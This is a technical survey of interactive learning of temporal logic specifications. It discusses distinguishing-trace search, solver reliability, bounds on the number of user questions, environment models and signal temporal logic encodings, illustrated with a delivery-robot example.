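*nl2spec* gives two readings of "a holds until b holds or always a holds": C = (a U b) ∨ G a and D = a U (b ∨ G a). A search can prove them equivalent. An empty first step turns both into false, and a first step containing *b* turns both into true. The step {a} leaves C unchanged and turns D into D ∨ G a. Both formulas in this new pair have the end value true. From this pair, an empty step again makes both false, a step with *b* makes both true, and {a} leads back to the same pair. No unexplored pairs remain, so no trace of one or more steps distinguishes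 C from D.

The list of visited pairs is also a proof that a separate program can check. The program only has to confirm that, for each pair, the end values agree and every step leads to a pair on the list or to two identical formulas.

C and D do disagree on the empty trace, which C accepts and D rejects. De Giacomo and Vardi exclude this trace from LTLf, whereas Roy and Huang allow it as a question unless an environment model is in use. The choice also matters for G F a and F G a. Both require *a* at the last step of a finite trace, so they agree on every nonempty one. On the empty trace, G F a holds and F G a fails. A person could hardly say whether an empty trace is acceptable, so a tool for people should exclude it and treat formulas that differ only on it as equivalent.

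In Roy and Huang's experiments with unrestricted traces, the learner that compared all rival formulas dropped an average of 12 to 20 equivalent ones per run, depending on the order of comparison, without asking the user anything. The learner can also use proofs of equivalence to decide when to stop.

### When the search runs out of budget

Because the worst case is so large, Roy and Huang limit each search to 100,000 pairs. A search that exceeds this limit returns a failure. Searches that follow an environment model also stop after 30 actions. If they reach that limit without finding a trace, the comparison is undecided and the learner skips the rival specification.

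If a tool treated every undecided comparison as proof of equivalence, it could delete the formula the user wants. Skipping a candidate without deleting it avoids this error, but the session may end with two formulas that might not be equivalent. Roy and Huang's guarantee of finding the right formula then no longer applies, because it assumes that the search finds a trace for every pair that is not equivalent. The limits did not affect any final result in their experiments, where candidates had a size of at most eight, but longer requirements would be more likely to reach the limits.

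### Wrong answers that nobody sees

If a search returns a wrong trace, evaluating both formulas on it exposes the error before the user sees it. A wrong "none exists" answer is harder to notice because there is no trace to check. The tool then deletes a candidate, possibly the right one, without asking the user the question that would have exposed the error.

Researchers who test SMT solvers make a similar distinction. *Once4All* (2025) defines an invalid model bug as one where a solver correctly reports that a formula is satisfiable but returns values that break its constraints. Substituting the values into the formula reveals the error. The paper defines a soundness bug as one where one solver reports that a formula is satisfiable and another reports that it is unsatisfiable, so detecting it takes a second solver.

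Solvers for temporal logic do make such errors. *SpecBCFuzz* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to provoke failures. To get formulas whose satisfiability depends on rare traces, the study started from 25 published specifications. One describes a mine pump that must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane. These requirements conflict only when both conditions occur together. Adding "at some point there is high water and methane" therefore makes the specification unsatisfiable, and a solver has to consider all of its parts to detect this. The researchers computed 346 such conditions, combined them with variants of the specifications produced by a genetic algorithm, and ran 21 solver configurations on the results. They took the majority verdict as correct, and if a solver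 disagreed, they reran it 100 times.

In total, 368,716 formulas triggered a fault, and 18 of the 21 configurations had at least one. These totals overstate the problem, because one old version of the solver BLACK crashed on 303,924 formulas, and its developers have since fixed the parser fault behind many of those crashes. Carvalho and colleagues grouped all the failures into 16 bugs. Only 153 formulas produced consistently wrong answers, 78 in the solver Aalta and 75 in one version of PLTL. Aalta also gave answers that changed between runs. BLACK, which LTLGuard uses, crashed or hung on some formulas but gave no wrong answers. The three versions of NuSMV that used binary decision diagrams showed no bugs. A standard benchmark of 3,723 formulas exposed none of the faults, so a solver's success on it is weak evidence of correctness.

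*Enhancing LTL Specifications and Solver Reliability through Search Techniques* (Carvalho, 2025) reports outside confirmation for 13 of the 16 bugs, including some that later versions had fixed. According to the thesis, PLTL reported that an unsatisfiable formula was satisfiable. A tool that required a valid trace would catch this error. Aalta's intermittent error is more worrying because, in one case, it gave the wrong answer in only one of 1,000 runs, so an ordinary test would probably miss it.

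These solvers handle infinite traces, and the fuzzer deliberately sought difficult formulas, but comparing two similar candidates also produces a difficult formula, since "B and not A" is either unsatisfiable or true only on unusual traces. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing also found soundness bugs in major commercial equivalence checkers, which hardware designers trust to show that a circuit matches its source program. The paper also expresses doubt about how much danger bugs in formal tools pose. For a learner, the harm depends on whether the wrongly deleted candidate was the one the user wanted.

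Requiring solvers to agree can guard against wrong answers. Carvalho ran six solver configurations in parallel. The fuzzer found three bugs that led to wrong answers when the fastest answer was accepted, but none when two solvers had to agree. On a separate set of 7,180 benchmark formulas, the agreeing solvers timed out 361 times, compared with 1,260 for NuSMV's decision-diagram method alone. But Carvalho also used that method as the reference for correct answers, so the test could not reveal an error that the method shared with the agreeing solvers.

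Roy and Huang implemented both exact methods, which allows a comparable check. In all 100 runs, the learner produced the same queries and formulas with MONA as with progression. The pool of short traces settled most of the comparisons, so this agreement tests the exact methods only on the rest. The pool is also a useful safeguard, because an exact method can then wrongly report that no distinguishing trace exists only for formulas that agree on every short trace.

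## How many questions are needed: proofs and selection rules

For any two formulas that differ, an exact search can find a trace that separates them, but the user must then judge that trace. With thousands of candidates, the length of a session depends on how many formulas each answer eliminates, which in turn depends on the traces the learner shows.

### The same loop for programs

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) used a similar cycle of questions to generate loop-free programs from a library of components. One use was analyzing malware, whose authors often disguise their code. A disguised program is hard to reason about but easy to run, so the method treats it as an oracle, supplying an input and observing the output.

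As *Sciduction* (2012) describes it, the method first runs the disguised program on one or more random inputs, and an SMT solver finds a program that fits the results. The solver then looks for a second program that also fits, and an input on which the two give different outputs. Running the disguised program on that input eliminates at least one of them. The process ends when no such second program exists. Suppose the only result so far is that input 2 gives output 4. Both x + x and x × x fit, but on input 3 they give 6 and 9, so running the disguised program on 3 will rule out at least one.

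As Le Goues (2020) explains in *Lecture Notes*, the solver can search for programs because the encoding describes a program with numbers. Each component has a variable for the line on which it runs, and each of its inputs has a variable for the line that supplies the value. Constraints put components on different lines, ensure that every value exists before a component uses it, and require the right output for each example. In one test in *Sciduction*, the method took a disguised program that multiplied by 45 using a loop and three flags, and reduced it to four lines of shifts and additions in less than half a second.

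Each part of the method has a counterpart for temporal formulas:

| Programs | Temporal formulas |
|---|---|
| program built from the library | formula up to a size limit |
| input | trace |
| output | "acceptable" or "not acceptable" |
| disguised program | user |
| distinguishing input | distinguishing trace |
| no second program fits | no two surviving formulas differ |

A single run of a program may separate many candidates at once, because the program can return any of a large set of numbers. For example, if the candidates are x + 0, x + 1 and so on up to x + 7, the output on any one input identifies the right candidate. A verdict on a trace, however, is only yes or no, so it splits the candidates into at most two groups.

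*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) later presented a general theory of learners that query an oracle. In its terms, the 2010 method uses four kinds of query. In a positive-witness query, the learner asks for an example of correct behaviour. In a correctness query, which the method uses sparingly, it asks whether a candidate is right. The loop for temporal formulas needs only the other two: the membership query and the distinguishing-input query. In a distinguishing-input query, the learner asks for another candidate that fits the examples and an input that separates it from the current one. A solver can answer this without knowing what the user wants, so the user has to answer only the membership queries.

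### At least one class per answer

The candidates can be grouped into n classes of equivalent formulas. For each question, the learner shows the user a trace that satisfies one remaining candidate, A, and violates another, B. Equivalent formulas are satisfied by the same traces, so accepting the trace eliminates B's whole class and rejecting it eliminates A's. Correct answers never eliminate the class of the formula the user wants, because the user accepts exactly the traces that satisfy that formula. Each answer therefore removes at least one class and at least one always remains, so the learner can ask at most n − 1 questions.

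Roy and Huang prove this bound for their learner, and also prove that it ends with a formula equivalent to the target, which is the formula the user has in mind. Their theorem requires several conditions:

- The target is among the formulas that the learner searches.
- The search finds a trace for every pair of formulas that are not equivalent.
- The learner compares its current hypothesis with every surviving rival, instead of stopping after a shortlist.
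- The learner does not exclude formulas on the basis of hints from the user.
- The session does not run out of comparisons.

The bound covers only the questions that refine the hypothesis, not the traces the user labels at the start or in a final test. With a million classes, it allows up to 999,999 questions, more than any user would answer. In practice, the learner asked about six questions on average after ten initial traces, so the theorem is more useful for guaranteeing that the session ends correctly than for estimating its length.

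In the worst case, identifying one of n classes takes at least log₂ n yes-or-no questions, rounded up, because q answers have only 2^q possible outcomes. This lower bound is 3 questions for eight classes and 20 for a million. How close a learner can get to it depends on how the candidates overlap.

### Eight candidates, three questions or seven

Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants a delivery within N steps, where N could be any whole number from 1 to 8. A trace whose first delivery is at step 5 satisfies the candidates with N = 5, 6, 7 and 8 and violates the other four, so either answer leaves four candidates. If the owner wants N = 6, they accept this trace, reject one with the first delivery at step 7, and accept one with the first delivery at step 6, which leaves only N = 6. The same procedure finds any of the eight candidates in three questions, which matches the lower bound.

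Now suppose the robot must deliver exactly once, at step N. A trace with one delivery satisfies at most one candidate, and a trace with two deliveries satisfies none. Each useful question therefore tests a single formula, and a "no" eliminates only that formula. The owner may have to answer "no" up to seven times. If all eight candidates are equally likely, the average is about 4.4 questions.

Three questions are enough again if the wording changes slightly, so that the robot must deliver at step N but may also deliver at other times. A trace with deliveries at steps 1 to 4 then satisfies four of the eight candidates, and each question can halve the candidates that remain.

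### Choosing the next trace

LTLTalk takes the two candidates its natural-language model ranks likeliest and shows the user the first trace it finds that distinguishes them. This accounts for what the user probably meant, but not for how the trace affects the other candidates. Mendoza and colleagues point out that the tool may need n − 1 traces. In the deadline example, suppose the ranking is N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the owner wants N = 8. The tool first shows a delivery at step 2. The owner accepts it, which eliminates only N = 1, and the same thing happens six more times. Ranking works better when the robot must deliver exactly once. No trace is then guaranteed to eliminate more than one candidate, so it makes sense to test the likeliest one first, and a "yes" ends the session immediately.

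Danas and colleagues consider all k candidates together. Their method, maximal semantic differencing, produces one trace per candidate that satisfies that candidate and violates as many of the other k − 1 as possible. Violating each of the others is a soft constraint, which the solver tries to satisfy but may break. Danas and colleagues added a keyword for soft constraints to Alloy and used Z3 to solve them. The tool translates the problem once and then calls the solver once per candidate. The user sees the resulting traces and picks the one that matches the command.

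This suits candidates that exclude one another. For the eight exact delivery times, each trace satisfies only its own formula, so the owner can identify the right formula by choosing one trace, but may have to read all eight first. It works less well for deadlines. The trace for N = 5 has its first delivery at step 5, so it violates the four shorter deadlines but must satisfy the three longer ones. An owner who wants N = 5 would find the traces for N = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 all acceptable, and choosing one of them would not reveal the deadline.

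ARTEMIS, the tool that Mendoza and colleagues built, can generate hundreds of candidates for one English requirement, so it looks for a balanced trace, which about half of the remaining candidates accept. Let n_allow(t) be the number of candidates that accept trace t, and n_disallow(t) the number that reject it. If the user accepts t, the n_disallow(t) candidates disappear, and if the user rejects it, the n_allow(t) candidates do. ARTEMIS looks for the trace that maximises

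min(n_allow(t), n_disallow(t)),

which is the number of eliminations it can count on whatever the user answers. For the eight deadlines the best value is 4, and for the eight exact delivery times it is 1.

A brute-force search for this trace would try every pattern of acceptance and rejection. For three candidates, one pattern is φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ ∧ φ₃, and a model checker can look for a trace that satisfies it. There are 2^n patterns for n candidates, so ARTEMIS first compares the candidates in pairs. If every trace that satisfies φ₁ also satisfies φ₂, it can skip all patterns that contain φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂. If no trace satisfies both, it can skip all patterns that contain φ₁ ∧ φ₂. When the candidates form a chain, each accepting every trace that the one before it accepts, only n + 1 patterns remain. The eight deadlines form such a chain, which reduces 256 patterns to 9.

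Other sets have fewer of these relations, so ARTEMIS also divides the candidates into groups of at most d, keeping related formulas together where it can. It searches for a balanced pattern within each group and requires a single trace to satisfy the chosen patterns of all the groups. Mendoza and colleagues set d to 10 in their evaluation. For 100 candidates, that means at most 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 patterns instead of about 10^30. The tool is guaranteed to find the best trace only if d is at least n, because the most balanced pattern overall may not be balanced within every group.

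Roy and Huang's learner has a less computationally demanding option, which they call "split". For each rival, it takes the first short trace that separates the rival from the current hypothesis and counts how many candidates accept that trace. It starts with the rival whose trace divides the candidates most evenly. It considers only one trace per rival, so it may miss a better one. In their experiments, this ordering reduced the average number of questions by at most 3% compared with taking the smallest formulas first.

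### Testing the logarithmic claim

Mendoza and colleagues state that balanced traces reduce the worst case from order n questions to order log n, where n is the number of candidates. Their proof, however, excludes a fraction of possible candidate sets that shrinks to zero as n grows. It starts from the fact that most acceptance patterns are nearly balanced. Of the 256 patterns for eight candidates, 182 have three, four or five candidates accepting. For 100 candidates, about 96% of patterns have between 40 and 60 accepting. If every collection of satisfiable patterns is equally likely, almost every large candidate set has at least one nearly balanced trace.

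Real candidates are alternative readings of the same requirement, so they are not a random draw. A typical set in this count would allow about half of the 256 patterns, whereas the deadlines and the exact delivery times allow only nine each. For the deadlines, the number of candidates accepting ranges from 0 to 8 across the nine patterns, so one pattern splits the candidates evenly. For the exact delivery times, one pattern has no candidates accepting and the other eight have one each. Two sets with equally few patterns can therefore be at opposite ends of the range of questions needed, and counting over all possible sets cannot show which kind a user will meet.

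Mendoza and colleagues acknowledge that if the candidates are mutually exclusive, no trace can guarantee more than one elimination. For n such candidates, the worst case is still n − 1 questions, with or without balancing. The claim of logarithmic growth is more plausible for the requirements that ARTEMIS handles, because it builds candidates from templates such as "immediately", "within N ticks" and "eventually", which tend to include one another. In simulations, its question counts followed a logarithmic trend. Requirements that fix an exact time or an exact number of events would be a harder test.

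An example from ARTEMIS shows the limit of halving. ARTEMIS has nine candidates for "shall latch an autopilot pullup" and reaches the right one in three questions. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight candidates, so if all nine differ, at least one of the others would need a fourth question.

### Finding the shortest session

Balancing optimizes only the next question. Planning the shortest possible session is much harder. Jha and Seshia prove that identifying a target with the fewest queries is NP-hard, even when the candidates and examples are finite. Their proof uses the set cover problem, which is to find the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. Each wrong candidate is an element, and each example corresponds to the set of wrong candidates it eliminates, so an efficient way to find the fewest examples would also solve set cover efficiently.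 The proof is for learners that can ask whether a hypothesis is correct, but Jha and Seshia note that it extends to a version of the 2010 method that cannot ask this.

They also relate the number of questions to the teaching dimension of a set of candidates, which is the number of labelled examples that a teacher who knows the target would need to single it out in the hardest case. In the worst case, a learner needs at least this many questions and may need many more. For the eight exact delivery times, the teaching dimension is 1, since one accepted trace identifies the target, but the learner may ask seven questions before it finds that trace. For the eight deadlines, it is 2, since the teacher shows that a delivery at step N is acceptable and that a first delivery one step later is not.

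The teaching dimension can be as high as n − 1, a limit that Jha and Seshia take from earlier work by Goldman and Kearns. Adding a contradictory formula to the eight exact delivery times reaches this limit. No trace satisfies that formula, so singling it out requires rejecting eight traces, one for each of the other candidates.

### What a finite set of traces can pin down

So far the number of candidates has been finite. Without a size limit there are infinitely many formulas, and even a teacher who knows the target may be unable to single it out with finitely many traces. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) studies when a teacher can do so. A finite set of labelled traces characterises a formula within a class if the formula fits the labels and every other formula in the class that fits them is equivalent to it.

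Their opening example amounts to comparing "eventually deliver" with every possible deadline. A trace that delivers just after a deadline rules out that deadline, but no finite set of traces rules out all of them. Among the traces in a finite set that "eventually deliver" accepts, the latest first delivery happens at some step m. The formula "deliver within m steps" accepts the same traces and rejects the others, which contain no delivery. The argument applies to both finite and infinite traces.

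For finite traces, ten Cate and colleagues completely classify combinations of operators by whether they allow characterisation, and find that few do. Formulas built from X, "and" and a strict version of F that looks only at later steps always have a characterising set, as Fortin and colleagues had shown earlier. Formulas built from ordinary F and "and" do not always have one. For example, F(pickup ∧ deliver) requires both events at one step, while a rival formula requires a sequence of n alternating pickups and deliveries, starting with a pickup, each at the same step as the last or later. A step with both events satisfies the whole sequence. Without such a step, the sequence takes at least n steps, so if n exceeds the length of every trace in the set, the labels fit both formulas.

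On finite traces, formulas built from X and "or" do not always have a finite characterising set either. The formula *deliver* agrees with "deliver now or exactly n steps from now" on every trace of at most n steps. The infinite trace {};({deliver})^ω separates *deliver* from all of these alternatives at once, because it has no delivery at the first step but one at every later step. On infinite traces, formulas built from X, "and" and "or" always have a finite characterising set, but formulas built from F and "and" still do not, nor do those built from G and "or".

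In full LTLf, no finite set of labelled traces can single out a formula. Take A = G(pickup → F deliver) and a set of labelled traces with at most n steps each. The formula "A, and the trace has at most n steps" fits the same labels but rejects every longer trace. If a formula already rejects all longer traces, adding "or the trace has more than n steps" makes it accept them all and still fit the labels. Roy and Huang's learner therefore needs its size limit to identify the target from a finite number of answers, as well as for speed.

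Richer examples can help. A transfinite trace continues after infinitely many steps, so it can have an endless idle period followed by a delivery. Such a trace satisfies "eventually deliver" and violates every deadline. Nobody could watch it, so ten Cate and colleagues also introduce schematic examples, which are patterns that each stand for many finite traces. The pattern {}*;{deliver} means any number of idle steps followed by a delivery. It counts as a positive example only if every trace it describes satisfies the formula, so it separates "eventually deliver" from all deadlines at once. Formulas built from strict F, "and" and "or" always have a finite characterising set of schematic examples. The robot's owner would be asked "is a delivery acceptable however long it takes?", which requires a judgement about infinitely many traces instead of one.

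### Correct answers and a target among the candidates

Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle answers every query correctly. This assumption is reasonable when the oracle is a program, but people make mistakes, and halving includes no extra questions that could reveal one. If an owner who wants a delivery within 6 steps wrongly rejects a delivery at step 5, two later correct answers lead to N = 4 without contradicting the mistake.

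The proofs also assume that the target formula is among the candidates. Danas and colleagues found that the ten most likely translations of a command included the right formula 98–99% of the time, compared with 78–80% for the top translation alone. For the remaining 1–2% of commands, no choice of questions can identify the right formula. *Sciduction* describes the same risk for programs. If the library cannot express the right program, the method may find no program that fits the examples, or it may return a wrong program that fits them all.

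Suppose the owner wants a delivery within 10 steps, but the longest deadline among the eight candidates is 8. The owner correctly accepts traces with first deliveries at steps 5, 7 and 8, and the learner returns N = 8. A trace with its first delivery at step 9 would expose the error, but the learner never shows it to the owner because all eight candidates reject it, so it can't tell them apart.

Roy and Huang's learner can test the final formula on fresh random traces, including traces on which all the candidates agreed. If the formula misclassifies more than 5% of such traces, it has less than a 5% chance of passing 60 tests. This guarantee holds even if the target was never a candidate. However, the user must judge 60 more traces correctly, and the tests can easily miss errors that appear only on traces the random generator rarely produces.

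## Restricting traces to what the environment allows

So far, a search could put any propositions into any step of a trace. For the delivery robot's two formulas, A = G(pickup → F deliver) and B = G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), the search returned {pickup, deliver}, in which the robot picks up and delivers in the same step. If the shelf and the customer are in different rooms, this cannot happen. The owner might reject the trace because it looks like a recording fault, and the learner would then delete A, which may be the formula the owner wants.

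An environment model prevents such questions. It describes the possible starting states and what each action does. The search then covers only feasible traces, which are those the model can produce.

### Starting states, transitions and labels

In a SAT encoding, an environment model adds variables for the state at each step and three groups of constraints. The first requires the state at step 0 to be a possible starting state. The second lets state t follow state s only if some action leads from s to t. The third links states and actions to propositions, so that *deliver*, for example, is true exactly when the robot delivers. Biere and colleagues used the same kinds of constraint in 1999 to describe circuits.

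Suppose the delivery robot can hold only one object. One new variable per step, full@i, records whether the robot is holding an object when step i begins:

- full@0 is false.
- If pickup@i is true, full@i is false and full@(i+1) is true.
- If deliver@i is true, full@i is true and full@(i+1) is false.
- If neither is true, full@(i+1) equals full@i.

These constraints exclude {pickup, deliver}, because full@0 would have to be both true and false. They also exclude {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}, because the pickup at step 0 makes full@1 true and the pickup at step 1 requires it to be false.

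The last constraint is easy to leave out because it only describes what stays the same. Without it, the solver could return {pickup};{};{pickup};{deliver}, in which the object vanishes from the robot's hand during the idle step. That trace satisfies A and violates B, so the owner would have to judge it. A model must include what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, a difficulty AI planning researchers call the frame problem.

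### LTLTalk's blocks world

In LTLTalk, Gavran and colleagues use a much richer model, which includes the robot's position, the items on each tile and in the robot's hands, and whether each tile is dry, wet or a wall. The robot can move one tile in any of four directions or pick up items. They write the facts that must always hold, the effects of actions and the starting state as LTL formulas, so the model and the candidate specifications can go into the same solver query.

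For a robot on tile (2, 4) that moves one tile to the right, the constraint amounts to

G(at(2, 4) → X(right → (at(3, 4) ∧ ¬wall(3, 4)))).

The action appears in the same step as its result, so the robot is already on tile (3, 4) when *right* is true. Other constraints keep items out of walls and require exactly one action per step, so the robot cannot pick something up while moving.

When LTLTalk prepares a question, the solver chooses the starting world as well as the robot's actions. The choice of world matters for a command such as "take one red item" because, if every item on the tile were red, no trace in that world could separate "one red item" from "one item of any colour". That is why the green triangle in LTLTalk's first question is the only item on its tile. The generated world must still obey all the constraints on tiles and items.

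Generating a distinguishing example on a world of 14 by 10 tiles took less than a second on average. Gavran and colleagues also tried preparing the distinguishing worlds in advance, as part of the search for candidates. This raised the average wait for the first candidates to 70 seconds, and the solver hit its 120-second limit ten times.

### Equivalence relative to an environment

The best question for the delivery robot's owner depends on what the robot can do:

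| Abilities of the robot | Shortest feasible trace that separates A and B |
|---|---|
| can pick up and deliver in one step | {pickup, deliver} |
| cannot do both at once, holds two or more objects | {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} |
| cannot do both at once, holds one object | none |

In the last case, A and B agree on every feasible trace. After a pickup, the robot's hand is full until it delivers, so it cannot pick up anything else before then. Any feasible trace that satisfies A therefore also satisfies B, and any trace that satisfies B, feasible or not, satisfies A.

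Roy and Huang define two formulas as equivalent relative to an environment if they agree on every feasible trace. In symbols, with L(E) for the set of feasible traces and L(φ) for the set of traces that satisfy φ, the condition is

L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅,

where △ collects the traces that belong to exactly one of the two sets. Logically equivalent formulas always meet this condition, but formulas that meet it need not be logically equivalent, as A and B show. An environment can therefore merge classes of candidates but never split them. If N_E classes remain, Roy and Huang prove that their learner asks at most N_E − 1 questions after the initial traces, and ends with a formula equivalent to the target relative to the environment.

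The proof requires a complete search of the feasible traces, because random runs of the robot might miss the one that separates two formulas. Roy and Huang's progression search rewrites both formulas after each step. They extend it to track the state of the environment and follow only the available actions.

For the robot that can carry only one object, this search reaches only two situations. At the start, the robot's hand is empty and neither formula requires a delivery. After a pickup, the hand is full and both formulas require a delivery. The robot can then only wait or deliver, and delivering returns it to the first situation. Both formulas are true if the trace ends while the hand is empty and false if it ends while the hand is full, so no feasible trace separates them. If the robot could carry two objects, it could pick up a second before delivering the first, which would make B false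 while A could still be true.

### Hundreds of rivals that no longer matter

One of Roy and Huang's test environments is Taxi, a small simulated world where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The proposition *p* is true while the passenger is in the taxi, and *g* is true once the taxi has delivered the passenger. The formula F g requires a delivery, while F(p ∧ F g) requires the passenger to be in the taxi and a delivery to follow. If traces are unrestricted, the trace {g} separates the formulas because it satisfies only F g, but in Taxi they are equivalent because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up.

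In other environments, formulas become equivalent for different reasons. In Office world, a grid of rooms with coffee, mail and plants, the robot always starts on an unmarked tile, so any formula that requires it to start at the coffee machine is equivalent to "false". In DoorKey, where a robot needs a key to open a locked door, "the door stays closed until the robot has the key" is equivalent to "the robot eventually has the key".

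Such cases are common. When the learner compared all rivals, it dropped an average of 296 to 310 equivalent formulas per run in these environments, compared with 12 to 20 on unrestricted traces. The two sets of experiments had different targets, so this is not a controlled comparison. But a larger pool of candidates cannot explain the difference, because the environment runs generated about 57,000 formulas on average, compared with 916,000 for unrestricted traces.

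The drawback is that the learner returned the target formula itself less often when traces were restricted to the environment. It did so in 30 of 80 runs, compared with 85 of 100 runs on unrestricted traces. In all 80 restricted runs, the returned formula was equivalent to the target relative to the environment.

### When the robot moves or the model is wrong

Merging formulas is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose the owner wants B and the robot can hold only one object at a time. Roy and Huang's learner tries smaller formulas first, so it would choose A over B without querying the owner about the difference. If the owner later fits the robot with a basket, A allows it to collect five objects before making a single delivery.

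Whether any run separates two formulas can depend on the map. One example is the command "avoid room 1 until you go to landmark 1", from Danas and colleagues. The correct formula is (¬room_1) U landmark_1, and the mistranslation is (¬landmark_1) U room_1. On their map, the landmark is inside the room, and some runs satisfy only the mistranslation. If the landmark were instead in the room's only doorway and the robot started outside, the robot would reach the landmark at the moment it entered the room. Both formulas would then require only that the robot enter, so no run would separate them. If the owner later opened a second door, the robot could enter without passing the landmark, and that run would satisfy only the mistranslation.

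People do reuse formulas in new environments. *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes a rule from a 5-by-5 grid, that a robot must keep returning to a blue region, and applies it to a 7-by-7 grid with a different layout. A learner could prepare for this by keeping merged formulas as a group and repeating the search when the environment changes. LTLTalk avoids part of the problem because its solver chooses the starting world. "One red item" and "every red item" agree when a tile holds a single red item, but the solver can add another to tell them apart.

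A faulty model can cause the same harm even if the robot stays where it is. If the model allows too much, the user sees an impossible trace and may complain. If it allows too little, the search finds no trace and the learner drops a candidate without asking the user, so the mistake stays hidden.

Models often leave out the possibility that an action fails. Danas and colleagues omit random effects from theirs, and Roy and Huang turned off the rain in Taxi to make every action predictable. Suppose the one-object robot picks up a parcel, accidentally drops it, picks it up again and delivers it. This trace satisfies A and violates B because it contains two pickups before a delivery. A and B are equivalent under the model only because it leaves out such accidents.

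### Leaving out detail

A precise model makes the search slower, so Danas and colleagues' tool needed 3 to 20 seconds for ten candidates with grid positions but 1 to 2 seconds without them. With the positions, the search takes 3 seconds if the solver finds no trace for any candidate and 20 seconds if it finds one for each.

The difference comes from the size of the search space. A robot on an 8-by-8 grid has 64 possible positions at each step, so there are about 10^18 sequences of ten positions, ignoring which moves are possible. With four rooms instead of 64 positions, there are about a million sequences of the same length. The candidate formulas mention only rooms and landmarks, so the exact positions do not affect whether a trace satisfies them.

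Before a robot can perform a sequence of rooms, or an animation can show it, a planner has to fill in the path, and this can change which formulas the trace satisfies. An abstract trace might satisfy "never enter room 1" by going straight from the hall to a landmark, but if the only real path crosses room 1, the finished motion violates the formula. Extra steps can also change whether a trace satisfies a formula with X. The abstract trace {pickup};{deliver} satisfies G(pickup → X deliver), but a path with two steps of driving turns it into {pickup};{};{};{deliver}, which does not. A tool should therefore evaluate both candidates again on the finished motion.

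Danas and colleagues left this refinement to future work, though they expected it to be faster than searching for a detailed trace directly. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022) describes a similar process for adding skills to a robot that cannot complete its task. A symbolic search generates a candidate skill, and a second program tries to implement it physically. If that fails, the program passes new constraints back to the symbolic search, which generates a different one. A learner could handle distinguishing traces the same way, using each failed motion to correct the abstract model.

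### Speed limits and margins

Robots also move through continuous space, with limits on speed and acceleration. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes such behaviour with numerical thresholds and time bounds. For example, F[0,5](x ≥ 10) requires a robot's position x to reach at least 10 metres within 5 seconds.

Rival STL formulas arise much as rival LTL formulas do. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) turns an ambiguous instruction into a scored set of candidates. In *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022) build candidates from a description and ask the user for any missing time bounds. They also insert delays into the user's demonstration and ask whether the slower version is still acceptable.

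Suppose the candidates are F[0,5](x ≥ 10) and F[0,3](x ≥ 10), and the robot starts at x = 0. Any trace that reaches x ≥ 10 within 3 seconds also does so within 5, so a trace that distinguishes the candidates must first reach x ≥ 10 after 3 seconds but no later than 5. The robot's top speed determines whether such a trace exists.

If the robot in a trace arrives only slightly too late to satisfy a formula, the trace makes a poor question, because a small error in the robot's motion could change the verdict. STL has a measure of how clearly a trace satisfies a formula, called robustness. *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definition. The robustness of x ≥ 10 at a given moment is x − 10. "Eventually" takes the largest value in its interval and "always" the smallest, while "or" takes the larger of two values and "and" the smaller.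 "Not" reverses the sign. The trace satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

The margin of a distinguishing trace is the smaller of two amounts: how far one formula is from failing, and how far the other is from holding. If a trace has a margin of 2.5 metres, it still separates the formulas when the robot's position is off by anything less than 2.5 metres at every moment. For the two deadlines, the best traces are:

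| Top speed (m/s) | Highest x by 3 s | x at 5 s | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | at most 4.5 | at most 7.5 | no distinguishing trace |

Without a speed limit, a trace can have the robot stand still for 3 seconds and then leap 20 metres, which separates the formulas clearly but is impossible for a real robot. With a limit of 2.5 m/s, the best trace has the robot drive at full speed, so that it is 2.5 metres short of the mark at 3 seconds and 2.5 metres past it at 5. Setting off one second late uses up the entire margin at 5 seconds. At 2 m/s, the robot reaches the mark at exactly 5 seconds, so the slightest delay makes it miss both deadlines. At 1.5 m/s, it always misses both, so the formulas are equivalent relative to its dynamics.

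Mixed-integer programming can find these traces. It optimises a quantity over real numbers and whole numbers together. With one position per second, a large constant M and a binary variable z_t for each second, the problem is to maximise the margin r subject to:

- x_0 = 0 and |x_{t+1} − x_t| ≤ top speed
- x_t ≤ 10 − r for t = 0 to 3
- x_t ≥ 10 + r − M(1 − z_t) for t = 0 to 5
- z_0 + z_1 + … + z_5 ≥ 1

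The second line makes the robot miss the 3-second deadline by at least r. If z_t is 1, the third line requires the robot to be at least r past the mark at second t. If z_t is 0, the large constant makes the condition always true. The last line requires at least one z_t to be 1, so the robot meets the 5-second deadline. At 1.5 m/s, the best r is −2.5, which is negative, so no trace works.

*Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates* (2021) uses binary variables in this way to plan a robot's motion, and notes that the problem stays linear if the dynamics and thresholds are linear. But solving time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) concluded that real-time use was limited to small systems.

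Better encodings have helped. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (Kurtz and Lin, 2022) encodes a choice among n options with about log₂ n binary variables, so the six possible arrival times above would need three variables instead of six. *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic* (2021) instead adds binary variables, but in a form that lets the solver discard bad options sooner. In one example, this cut the time to find an optimal path from 1 hour 25 minutes to 26 seconds, which is short enough that a user might wait for a question.

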